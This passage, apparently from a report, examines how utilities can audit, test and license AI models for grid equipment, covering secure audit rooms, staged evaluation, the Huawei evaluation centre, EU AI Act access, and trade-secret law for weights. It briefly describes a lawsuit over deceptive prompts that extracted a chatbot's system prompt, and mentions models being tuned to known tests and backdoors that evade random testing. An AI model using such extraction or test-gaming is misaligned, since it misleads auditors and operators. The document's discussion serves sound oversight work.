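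Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk of a leak. The vendor can keep the weights on its own servers and run the auditor's analyses there. Designing a safe interface for this is difficult because a result that looks harmless can reveal a weight. For example, if the interface reports that a weight multiplied by an input of 0.5 gives 1.5, the weight is 3. In another proposal, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the vendor then runs the finished tests on the real model.

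An auditor who needs more freedom can work in a secure room at the vendor's site. Courts already use similar arrangements for source code. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model protective order for patent cases, under which experts read the code on a secured computer with no network connection. The code's owner may watch them to prevent copying. An auditor of weights would also need powerful computers in the room to run experiments on the model.

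Contracts and professional rules also help protect a vendor's secrets. Financial auditors routinely handle secrets under confidentiality agreements, common standards and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues suggest that a vendor's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. That comparison is less reassuring for a small vendor whose auditor also advises its main rival, so the vendor should be able to reject such an auditor.

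Protected hardware could replace some of this trust by running agreed tests on a sealed model, as described earlier. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing the signed results and keeping the test questions secret from the vendor too, so the vendor cannot train the model to pass them. Users can later check that their answers come from the audited model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses the same kind of hardware for AI that helps assess grant applications.

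A signed result proves that a particular test ran on a particular model, but not that the test was a good one. The physical attacks described earlier also apply, so the vendor and auditor might choose a machine in a neutral data centre, where neither can open the server.

### From the vendor's site to live use

Suppose a utility wants to install the model that estimates the hottest temperature inside its transformers. It can evaluate the model in several stages, each exposing the grid to slightly more risk than the last.

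The utility's engineers start at the vendor's site, where faults are cheapest to fix. They check that the installation package works and that they can reproduce the vendor's accuracy figures. They also test the model on bad inputs, such as missing data from a sensor, a reading that has been stuck for an hour, or a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. These tests use synthetic data or the vendor's data, because the utility may not be allowed to take its own operating data to the vendor's site. The visit is also a good time to question the people who trained the model.

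Acceptance tests at the utility's site use the utility's own records. Before looking at any results, the engineers write down what counts as a failure, such as an estimate more than 5 °C below the measured temperature. They need some transformers with sensors in the windings so that they can compare the estimates with measurements. They choose readings that the vendor has never had, so the model cannot have memorised them, and include past heatwaves and faults. They also run the utility's existing temperature formula on the same records, and the utility can end the evaluation if the new model is no better.

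The model then runs beside the existing system, receiving live readings but controlling nothing. This stage, often called shadow operation, exposes problems that don't show up in stored records, including late data, unsynchronized clocks and sensor drift. It should last long enough to include the summer and winter peaks. It can't show how control-room staff will respond to the estimates, or what happens when their actions change the next readings.

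A limited live trial tests those effects. The utility might begin with a few transformers that have spare capacity, cap how far an estimate can raise the permitted load, and keep the old formula available as a fallback. It should decide beforehand which results would end the trial.

After an update, the utility has to repeat some of its evaluation, because the old version's test results do not carry over to the new one. Engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and examine the largest differences in output, then run the new version in shadow operation for a shorter period than before. They should keep part of the test data private, because a vendor that sees the same test before every release can end up tuning the model to it.

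### What a clean test record proves

If a model fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

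If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the utility can use the statistical rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, all 3,000 tests would pass only about 5% of the time. A single failure in the 3,000 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 630.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often the utility uses the model. If the model makes an estimate every ten minutes, it could still produce about 53 bad estimates a year, even with this clean record. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, the utility would need 300,000 clean tests.

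The tests also have to be independent and representative. Three thousand consecutive ten-minute readings cover only three weeks, and if those weeks were mild, they provide no evidence of how the model performs in a heatwave. Neighbouring readings are also so similar that the utility may have only a few independent tests. A utility that counts each day as one test would need more than eight years of shadow operation to reach 3,000 tests.

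Rare conditions need a separate count. If the records include ten severe storms and the model handled all of them, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26% for its failure rate in storms. Thousands of successes on calm days do not lower that limit. The rule also doesn't protect against a backdoor, because an attacker chooses the input instead of drawing it at random from normal operation. For rare and hostile cases, the utility has to rely on other evidence, such as formal proofs for a small network, or on hard limits outside the model.

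### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

The fullest precedent for restricted inspection of a vendor's product is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, opened it in November 2010 under an agreement with the UK government. The centre's staff examined Huawei's source code for flaws that could endanger UK telecommunications networks.

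Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, directed its technical work and decided which products it examined. It had 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. Permanent staff needed the level of security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Each year the government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

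The government and Huawei both had to trust the centre's premises. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that government security teams had approved the new premises and that Huawei had accredited the site to hold all its source code.

In 2018 the centre completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of whole deployments. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators. These issues included default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors in publicly reachable software. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. The board said it could give only "limited assurance" that operators could manage the risks in the long term.

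The centre also struggled to show that the code it read was the code running in British networks. Showing this requires a reproducible build, but Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, some of its tools could produce different programs from the same source, and components with the same version number differed significantly. By early 2019 the centre had managed a reproducible build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version.

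Huawei made some progress in 2020. It supplied eight builds that met the NCSC's requirements for matching source code to products and fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported that year. Yet the HCSEC Oversight Board saw "no overall improvement" in software quality over the year. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* describes an especially serious vulnerability from 2019, which Huawei fixed before anyone exploited it.

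The centre still depended on Huawei for material. In 2020, hardware arrived late for six of its nine requests, though the board found that this did not affect the centre's work. American sanctions caused bigger problems. Huawei had to transfer the centre to a new company to keep it running, and the NCSC feared that changes to Huawei's supply chain would make some new products too hard to assess. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying those products, and the government decided to remove Huawei from British 5G networks by 2027.

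### From source code to weights

Much of HCSEC's organisation would suit an AI vendor. The vendor pays, a public body chooses the work, vetted specialists do it in a building that both sides accept, and an outside firm checks the specialists' independence. One centre can serve several customers, as HCSEC served five network operators in 2018. This matters to water companies and small utilities, which could not each employ 39 specialists to examine a single supplier.

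Matching is easier for weights than for compiled code, because comparing hashes is enough, or attestation if the model is sealed. The inference code still needs a reproducible build. Retraining the model from its source and data to check for the same weights is much less practical, because it costs as much as the original training, and small differences in hardware or in the order of calculations can produce different weights.

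Inspecting a model's weights would achieve less than inspecting source code. HCSEC's specialists could recognise a memory error by reading a few lines of code, but inspectors of a model would spend their time on experiments, training records and the surrounding software. Repairing a model is also less certain than correcting a faulty line of code, because retraining it to fix one error may introduce others.

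### What the EU AI Act lets authorities see

A regulator can demand access that a vendor would refuse a customer. The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page explains that these include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but it does not list oil pipelines.

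The European Parliament and Council's amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under its recitals, a system has a safety function if the provider, usually the vendor, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant only to optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate work do not count. A model that disconnects an overheating transformer is therefore probably a safety component, while a load forecaster that helps a utility buy electricity cheaply probably is not. A model sold to increase a transformer's capacity is harder to classify, since its mistakes could also cause a fire. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines for classifying such systems until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

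For most high-risk infrastructure systems, the vendor does the required assessment itself. The procedure in the European Commission's *Article 43* relies on internal control and does not involve a notified body, the EU's term for an approved outside assessor. A vendor's declaration that its grid model complies with the EU AI Act therefore does not show that anyone independent has examined the model.

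National market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires providers to give them full access to documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary for their work. Providers can give this access remotely, through an interface with security safeguards. Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must make a reasoned request, show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and have already exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

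Article 74, which covers the authority that might investigate infrastructure models, does not mention weights or parameters. The Act does mention parameters in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, which covers assessments by notified bodies. Point 4.5 allows such a body, as a last resort, to examine the trained model "including its relevant parameters". But most infrastructure models do not go through this procedure, because vendors assess those systems themselves.

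Article 74 also preserves an authority's powers under the EU's general product-safety rules, Regulation 2019/1020. The authority can demand technical information and access to embedded software when it needs them to check compliance, and it can obtain samples of a product and reverse-engineer them. These powers plausibly cover weights inside an installed product, but this is untested because the high-risk requirements do not yet apply.

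If a vendor built its system on another company's general-purpose model, the authority may lack information that only the model's maker holds. Under the Act's 2024 text, as Springlex reproduces it, the authority can then ask the EU's AI Office, which has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant.

All this access comes with confidentiality duties. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code, and to request only the data they strictly need. They must also secure what they receive and delete it once they no longer need it. The article does not name weights, but weights can also be trade secrets, so the duty should cover them.

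The amendment postponed the requirements for critical infrastructure and the other listed uses to 2 December 2027, as AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* confirms. AI built into certain regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The amendment's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. Until the requirements apply, an operator that wants a vendor to meet them has to negotiate this with the vendor. Even afterwards, the access rights in Article 74 will belong to authorities, not customers. Operators will receive instructions for use, which must include the system's accuracy and known limits, but they will have no general right to inspect the model.

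### Trade agreements and source code

Some trade agreements limit a government's power to demand source code. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, one of the strictest, bars governments from requiring access to a foreign company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. Regulators and courts can still demand the code or algorithm for a specific investigation or legal case if they protect it from disclosure. A rule that every vendor of grid software must deposit its source code before selling it would probably conflict with this clause.

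The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, whose members include Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom, has a narrower ban that covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The ban therefore appears to leave Australia free to require the source code of some generator models, as AEMO does.

These clauses restrict governments, so a private utility can still ask for source code in a contract. Both agreements also exclude government procurement from the chapters containing the clauses, which lets many publicly owned operators do the same.

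Neither agreement defines source code to include weights, and weights do not fit the ordinary meaning of the term because nobody writes them. A vendor might argue that weights and architecture together form an algorithm, but the North American text protects only algorithms expressed in source code. Whether weights count as source code could even depend on how the vendor packages the model. Engineers who put a small network on a cheap controller often copy its weights into the program as a list of constants, which would make the load forecaster's 4,696 numbers part of the source code. The same numbers would probably fall outside the clause if they were stored in a separate weight file.

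In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in World Trade Organization negotiations, saying it wanted to preserve room for domestic regulation.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

The United States currently relies on voluntary commitments from the largest AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

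The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum internal standards a month later. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In a separate arrangement in May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government evaluate new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026).

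These commitments leave gaps for a utility. They cover the most powerful general models, not load forecasters, and AWS has not signed, even though it would install and run Claude at a customer's site. The auditor examines the company's controls, not whether a model gives sound advice about a particular grid. Customers have no right under the accord to read the auditor's report. A utility that wants to rely on an audit should ask the vendor which model version the auditor examined, with what level of access, and whether the audit covered the on-site installation or only the vendor's own cloud.

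## Contracts, confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law

Most of an operator's rights over a model come from its contract with the vendor. The vendor depends on the contract too, because no intellectual-property right clearly covers trained weights.

### Copyright in the weights

Copyright protects an author's expression, not how a system works. The vendor's training and inference code qualifies because programmers write it. Weights are less likely to qualify, because a training program calculates them automatically and each one has a purely technical function. *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a Wolters Kluwer legal blog post, treats the technical function as the harder obstacle. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) does not count an element as original when its function dictates its form. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, reaches a similar conclusion for the United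 States, where copyright excludes systems and methods of operation.

A compiler translates text that a programmer wrote, but the load forecaster's 4,696 weights have no such source text. They therefore differ from compiled software, which a vendor could cite as another string of numbers that people cannot read but copyright covers. A court might still accept the vendor's choice of data and layer sizes as authorship, though those choices do not determine the value of any particular weight.

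EU companies may also be able to use the separate 15-year right that EU law grants for substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. The Wolters Kluwer post argues that weights could qualify, but this looks weak on two points. A database consists of independent items that keep their value when taken out, as meter readings do, but a single weight is meaningless on its own. The CJEU also counts only money spent on collecting existing material, and training looks more like creating new material. The post answers that training organises information already present in the data. Even if a court agreed, the right would not normally help an American vendor, because only makers based in the EU can hold it.

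### Weights as trade secrets

Lawyers therefore tend to recommend trade-secret law. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) recommends copyright for the code and trade secrecy for the weights, datasets and prompts. Dreyfus (2026), a French intellectual-property firm, gives much the same advice. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive, sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The American definition is similar.

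A vendor can share a trade secret with customers without losing legal protection, as long as the customers have agreed to keep it confidential. Sealing the weights helps legally even though a skilled attacker may be able to break the seal, because the law requires only reasonable precautions. A vendor that e-mailed readable weights to ten utilities without any confidentiality agreement would have trouble showing that it had taken such precautions.

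If any customer can copy a very small model exactly from its answers, a court might decide that the weights are readily accessible to people in the field. The vendor would then lose trade-secret protection and could rely only on its contract.

Trade secrecy gives no monopoly either. A second vendor that trains a nearly identical forecaster on its own data has done nothing wrong.

### Reverse engineering without a contract, and with one

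American law forbids acquiring a trade secret by "improper means". The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and it expressly excludes reverse engineering. The Trade Secrets Directive likewise permits anyone who lawfully possesses a product to observe, study, disassemble or test it, unless a legally valid duty restricts them. So an operator that received readable weights without such a duty could analyse them and use what it learned.

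Vendors attach conditions for this reason. In the EU, the directive makes it unlawful, and not only a breach of contract, to use a secret in violation of a confidentiality agreement or a contractual limit on its use. The vendor can then ask a court to stop the use and have the files destroyed. It can also pursue a third party who knew, or should have known, where the secret came from.

The American position is less settled. Hrdy (2025), in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, doubts that standard terms of use, which millions of people accept without negotiating, create a duty of confidentiality. She notes that some courts have nevertheless treated a knowing breach of such terms as improper means. A summary of her work by Rutgers, her university, adds the constitutional argument that because a federal statute makes reverse engineering lawful, a state cannot treat the reverse engineering of a publicly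 distributed model as misappropriation. However, the same statute largely disclaims any intention to displace other trade-secret remedies, which weakens the argument.

Operators should not rely on this debate, because they normally negotiate and sign their agreements, the model is not public, and an express promise of secrecy fits the statute's wording about breach of a duty.

### Rights under the EU Software Directive

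The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), usually called the Software Directive, gives users of computer programs some rights that no contract can remove. A licensee may observe, study and test how a program functions while loading, running or storing it, to work out the underlying ideas. The CJEU's *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012) confirmed this and held that copyright in a program does not extend to its functionality or the format of its data files.

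Decompiling, or turning machine code back into readable instructions, is lawful in narrower circumstances. The directive allows it when it is indispensable for making another program work with the first one, but the user may not use the results to build a substantially similar program. In *Top System* (2021), the CJEU also allowed a lawful purchaser to decompile a program to correct errors, as far as the correction requires and subject to any conditions in the contract.

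These rights clearly apply to the runtime that a vendor supplies with its model. If the runtime crashes whenever the clocks change, the operator may be able to decompile it and fix the fault. The rights cover the weights only if weights are part of a computer program, and the doubts about copyright apply here too.

A vendor that persuades a court that its weights are a program gains copyright, but its customers gain a right to study and test the weights regardless of the contract. If the weights are not a program, customers have no such right, and the vendor can restrict study and testing by contract. The CJEU accepted a similar result in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* in 2015, when it held that a database with no legal protection also falls outside the rules that protect database users.

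In either case the directive only removes a copyright objection. It does not oblige a vendor to hand over the key to sealed weights or to build in a function for calculating gradients. An operator that wants either has to ask for it in the contract.

### What is confidential, and where the model may run

Vendors often start by defining everything connected with the model as confidential. This causes problems in a control room, because the operator has legitimate uses for much of that material.

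| Material | Vendor's concern | Operator's need |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy is the whole working model | Backups, and access for its experts if the weights are readable |
| Fine-tuned versions | They contain most of the original model | Secrecy for its own data inside them |
| Activations, the values a network computes between input and output | They can help someone reconstruct the weights | Studying them after a bad answer |
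| Outputs | Enough of them can train an imitation | Acting on them, archiving them and passing them to neighbouring operators |
| Test results | They can help competitors and attackers | Showing them to regulators and other affected operators |

The model's outputs are best treated as the operator's own information, with a separate ban on using them to copy the model. Otherwise, a dispatcher who tells the neighbouring grid that a transformer is overheating, based on the model's estimate, would be disclosing confidential information.

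The duty of secrecy should last as long as the weights remain secret. Many confidentiality agreements expire after three or five years, and some American courts have treated information as unprotected once the agreement covering it ran out. Data about a grid's layout may stay sensitive for decades, so the operator needs the longer period too.

The agreement must also work in an emergency without amendment. If it names only the main control centre, an operator that moves to its backup site during a flood breaches the licence. A workable list of permitted sites and equipment includes backup sites, test laboratories and replacement hardware. Authorising people by role, such as "protection engineers and their contractors under equivalent duties", is easier than naming them. A vendor may reasonably want a log of who has opened readable weights.

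### Banning extraction without banning safety tests

McCabe, who spent twenty years negotiating technology agreements, reports that vendors usually forbid customers to reverse engineer or extract a model, or to train a competing system on its outputs. An operator should check what each ban covers. A ban on training "any model" on outputs would stop a utility from training an alarm system on its own historical records if they include the vendor's temperature estimates. A ban on retraining would stop it from adapting a forecasting model to a new industrial estate. Operators can more easily accept both bans if they cover only models that do the same job as the vendor's or that the operator supplies to others.

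The following clause is only an illustration, and a lawyer would need to adapt it to the governing law.

> **Illustrative clause on extraction and testing**
>
> 1. The Operator shall not reconstruct the Model's weights, or train another model to imitate the Model, except as paragraph 2 permits.
> 2. The Operator, and any tester bound by equivalent confidentiality duties, may test the Model for accuracy, safety and security. Tests may include automated queries, attempts to make the Model fail, analysis of its internal values and, where a test requires it, a temporary copy or approximation of the Model.
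> 3. The Operator shall use any such copy or approximation only for testing, keep it at the Approved Sites and delete it within 30 days after the test ends.
> 4. The Operator may report results to the Vendor, to any competent authority and to other operators at risk. It shall give the Vendor 30 days' notice before publishing them, unless delay would endanger people or the supply.

Suppose the contract contains only the first paragraph, without its exception. The utility's engineers want to know whether the transformer model's estimate ever falls when the load rises. They change one of the 20 inputs at a time and measure the slopes, which is also how someone would start to reconstruct the network. An outside expert then copies the network to prove limits on its output. The engineers have probably breached the contract, and the expert certainly has. In the EU, their use of the secret may also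 be unlawful.

The utility's lawyers will probably cancel the tests. If the engineers go ahead anyway and find a dangerous fault, they can't report it without admitting how they found it.

The exception is risky for the vendor because a dishonest operator could describe 370,000 extraction queries as a safety test. Paragraph 3 does not prevent this, but it leaves the operator with no lawful use for the resulting copy. The vendor can also add a technical query limit and lift it for agreed test periods.

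A confidentiality agreement also needs an exception for disclosures that the law requires. Steptoe, a law firm, describes a growing tension between keeping AI models secret and meeting European transparency duties. Under European privacy case law, a company may have to explain the logic of an automated decision to the person affected even when it claims a trade secret, though not necessarily by disclosing the algorithm. The Trade Secrets Directive also protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

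### Operator data and ownership of adapted weights

A vendor that receives meter readings or fault logs to adapt a model may also want to use them to improve its main product. Under the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), the supplier may use the buyer's data only to perform the agreement, unless the parties list other purposes in an annex. The buyer keeps all rights in the data, including versions that the supplier has cleaned, labelled or extended.

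These clauses set out fairly carefully who gets the datasets, but not who gets the model weights. A model trained on three years of incident logs is hard to describe as an extended version of those logs. An operator that adopts the wording unchanged could recover every log but have no claim to the model trained on them.

If a contract does not mention the adapted weights, the vendor usually keeps control of them. McCabe attributes this to a combination of ordinary clauses. One gives the customer the "output", defined narrowly as the immediate answers. Another assigns every "improvement" to the vendor, whoever contributed to it, and a final clause reserves all rights that the contract has not granted. McCabe finds that large customers negotiate price and service levels but seldom control of the adapted weights. He wants courts to examine these clauses more closely where they create exclusive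 control over something copyright deliberately leaves free.

His concern that vendors learn from every customer applies less to some business services than he suggests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard commercial terms generally rule out training on customers' content without permission. His examples are mainly cloud services, where customers cannot see what the model learns. Fine-tuning on an operator's own premises produces a file that the parties can name in the contract.

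Copyright in weights is so doubtful that a clause saying only that the operator "owns" the adapted version may achieve little. The contract should specify who holds the file, who may copy or run it, and whether the vendor may merge it into products for others. If the adaptation is a small add-on, the operator also needs the right to keep using the original model, because the add-on doesn't work without it.

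### Audits, incident notices and proof of deletion

The Commission's model clauses let the buyer audit the supplier once per calendar year, and again after a substantial modification. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interview and give access to its premises. The buyer pays its own auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes no fee if the audit finds that the supplier failed to meet its obligations. The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions.

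The clauses give the supplier no matching right to inspect the buyer. A vendor of readable weights will want one, to count copies and check access logs. Few operators would give a vendor's employee unsupervised access to a control centre, so a better choice is an independent auditor with security clearance who reports only whether the operator has complied.

Each side should also tell the other about security incidents. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers energy, water and other essential services, requires an operator to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. To meet these deadlines, the operator needs the vendor's engineers to answer quickly, even at weekends. The vendor should also report a suspected backdoor immediately, since a contract that allows it five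 working days could leave the operator unknowingly running a compromised model for a week. The operator should report lost disks, unexplained copying and stolen credentials to the vendor.

It is hard to prove that an operator has deleted the weights at the end of the contract. The model clauses require a supplier to destroy the buyer's data on request and, if asked, to provide "feasible evidence". For weights, such evidence might be a list of destroyed disks by serial number, a record that the decryption key no longer exists, and a signed statement from a responsible manager. None of this proves that nobody kept a copy. The deadline also has to match the operator's systems. An operator that keeps backups for 90 days cannot keep a promise to delete everything within 30.

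The operator may also need an exception to deletion. If a blackout leads to an inquiry, investigators will want to run the exact model that was in use. An independent custodian could keep one sealed copy for that purpose. Deleting the operator's logs from the vendor's servers does not remove what a model has already learned from them, so the contract must deal with that model's weights separately.

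### Liability and other people's copyright

Vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees paid in one year. If a utility pays €100,000 a year and a bad estimate from the model destroys a €3 million transformer, €2.9 million of the loss would be uncovered. The vendor could also face a large uncovered loss if the operator leaks a model that cost €5 million to develop. Each side tends to ask the other to accept unlimited liability for such losses. Separate limits for operational damage, data breaches and leaked weights are easier to agree on, especially if each limit matches an insurance policy.

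The contract needs a separate clause for third-party claims, because the weights may contain somebody else's copyrighted work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that if they do, downloading them to a company's server can be infringement, so an operator could be liable before it has used the model. Cooper and colleagues extracted almost an entire novel from one model, so McCabe's argument that weights do not embody the expression in their training data is too general.

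Two first-instance rulings in November 2025 reached different conclusions about whether model weights contained copies of training material. The High Court in London held, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy because they did not store Getty's pictures. A week later, in a case brought by the German music-rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were copies. The facts differed, since the Munich case concerned text that the models could reproduce. An operator in both countries should still assume that the same file could be lawful in one and unlawful in the other.

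Under the model clauses, the supplier must indemnify the buyer (cover the cost) for such claims if they result from "use of the AI System". An operator should have this wording extended to copying and storing the weights. Indemnity payments alone won't keep a control room running if a court orders the model destroyed, so the contract should also require the supplier to provide a lawful replacement or pay for the return to an older system.

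### Procurement rules and published licences

The European Commission drafted its model clauses for public bodies and describes them as a working document, not an official position. Cooley, a law firm, considers them useful to private companies as well. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also describes a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk, which would probably suit a load forecaster. The full version requires the supplier to test the system in the buyer's environment if asked. An optional clause covers source code, datasets and the reasons for choosing a model and its parameters. Its purpose is to explain decisions to the people they affect, so a utility that wanted this material for safety work would have to rewrite the clause. The model clauses give vendors little protection against copying, so that protection has to come from the main agreement.

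Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a component, such as a base model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A recital adds that suppliers need not compromise their trade secrets. If a vendor builds a transformer-protection system on another company's model, the vendor and that company must sign the agreement, and the utility is not a party. But a utility that substantially modifies a high-risk system, perhaps by retraining it, can itself become the provider under Article 25(1). It would then need the agreement and have to meet the Act's other requirements for providers. The utility's contract with the vendor should therefore state which kinds of retraining the vendor has already assessed.

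In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to forbid vendors from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without explicit consent, to settle intellectual-property rights, and to avoid dependence on one vendor. Under a July 2025 executive order on language models, agencies should, where practicable, avoid requiring vendors to disclose specific model weights, and should accept documents such as system prompts and evaluations instead. These rules do not bind private utilities, but a utility can put the same restriction on training in its own contracts.

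Licences for publicly downloadable models can restrict how infrastructure operators use them. Meta's acceptable-use policy for its Llama models prohibits their use in operating critical infrastructure, which it lists among activities that risk death or bodily harm. A utility planning to use Llama in a control room would therefore need Meta's written permission, or a different model. Meta's licence lets users own the modifications they make. Google's 2024 terms for its Gemma models count a separate model trained on Gemma's outputs as a derivative, so distilled copies fall under the same restrictions. The French company Mistral has released some weights for research only and requires a commercial licence for business use on a customer's own machines. Such licences usually provide the model as is, with no promise that it works.

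Sector rules affect contracts less directly. NERC's standard CIP-013 requires North American grid companies to have a plan for managing supply-chain risk when they buy certain important control systems. The plan must cover how vendors give notice of incidents, known vulnerabilities and employees who should lose access. It must also cover coordinating responses to incidents, checking that software is genuine and unaltered, and controlling remote access. The standard expressly excludes a contract's actual terms and the vendor's performance of them from enforcement, so a grid company can comply by asking for a term even if the vendor refuses it.

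NIS2 requires operators to manage the security of their direct suppliers, taking account of each supplier's vulnerabilities and development practices, but it does not set a standard contract for utilities. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 lists contract terms, including audit rights, incident notice and the disposal of information when the contract ends. The regulation binds cloud providers and other digital companies, but a utility can use these terms as a checklist.

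| Instrument | Status for a private utility | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | Voluntary | On-site tests, data limits, yearly audit, indemnity |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Binding only if it is the provider of a high-risk system | Information and technical access from component suppliers |
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Not binding | Ban on training with the customer's data |
| Llama and Gemma licences | Binding if it accepts them | Permission to modify, with limits on use |
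| CIP-013 | Binding for certain grid systems | Incident and vulnerability notices, software checks |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law | Supplier security, fast incident reporting |

None of them supplies a balanced rule on extraction and safety testing, which the parties have to write themselves.

### Recent disputes over models and distillation

Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers think companies are turning to trade-secret litigation because intellectual-property protection for AI is limited. Recent cases show that a claimant has to prove a lot.

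In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, sued the Canadian company Pathway Medical. It alleged that Pathway used someone else's professional licence number to get unlimited access, then used deceptive prompts to extract the chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. Hrdy thought the alleged impersonation made the claim look strong at first, but questioned whether instructions that a few clever prompts can reveal are secret. The law firm Troutman (2025) raised the same doubt and noted that the defence could call the prompts reverse engineering. Operators use similar prompts in security tests, which is another reason to authorise those tests in writing.

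Later in 2025, the AI company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had obtained its secrets through former xAI employees. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the case without letting xAI try again, because its revised complaint still did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. If a vendor's weights reach a rival through a utility's former engineer, the vendor's suit against the rival could fail for the same reason, even if the engineer's own breach is clear.

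The legality of distillation is still unclear, as the trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler told *The New York Times* in June 2026 (Beck Reed Riden, *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*). The White House has accused Chinese companies of using distillation to gain an edge (Ruwitch, 2026, *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft*). Copyright may offer little help, because much AI output may belong to nobody, a problem that *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) raises about Anthropic's complaints.

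Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* gives both sides of the argument over whether distillation is like reverse engineering. A competitor that pays for access to a model and studies its answers resembles one that buys a machine and takes it apart. But a vendor can argue that distillation captures the model's underlying reasoning and learned knowledge, which no buyer of a finished product receives. This distinction is doubtful, because taking a machine apart also reveals costly engineering. A negotiated ban on distillation gives a vendor a stronger claim, at least against the customer who signed it.

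### What an agreement can do after a leak

A contract deters people who expect the other side to catch them. If the vendor has a probability p of detecting and proving a leak, and can then recover damages D, a dishonest recipient who would gain G from selling the model expects to lose money only if

p · D > G

If liability is limited to €2 million and there is a 10% chance that a leak can be proved, the expected cost of leaking the weights is €200,000, so selling them to a rival for €1 million would be profitable. Most utilities have far more to lose than damages, including their licence, so this calculation applies better to an employee or contractor. But employees and contractors are usually not parties to the agreement, and few of them could pay €2 million. The operator should have them sign their own confidentiality undertakings, though criminal law may deter them more.

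Proof is difficult because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a leaked copy can be matched to the customer that lost it only if it still carries a fingerprint. Access logs can narrow the search, but the suspected operator keeps them, so the contract can require it to preserve them and cooperate with an investigation. A claim can also fail if it is brought too late. The Trade Secrets Directive caps the limitation period at six years, and national law may set a shorter one.

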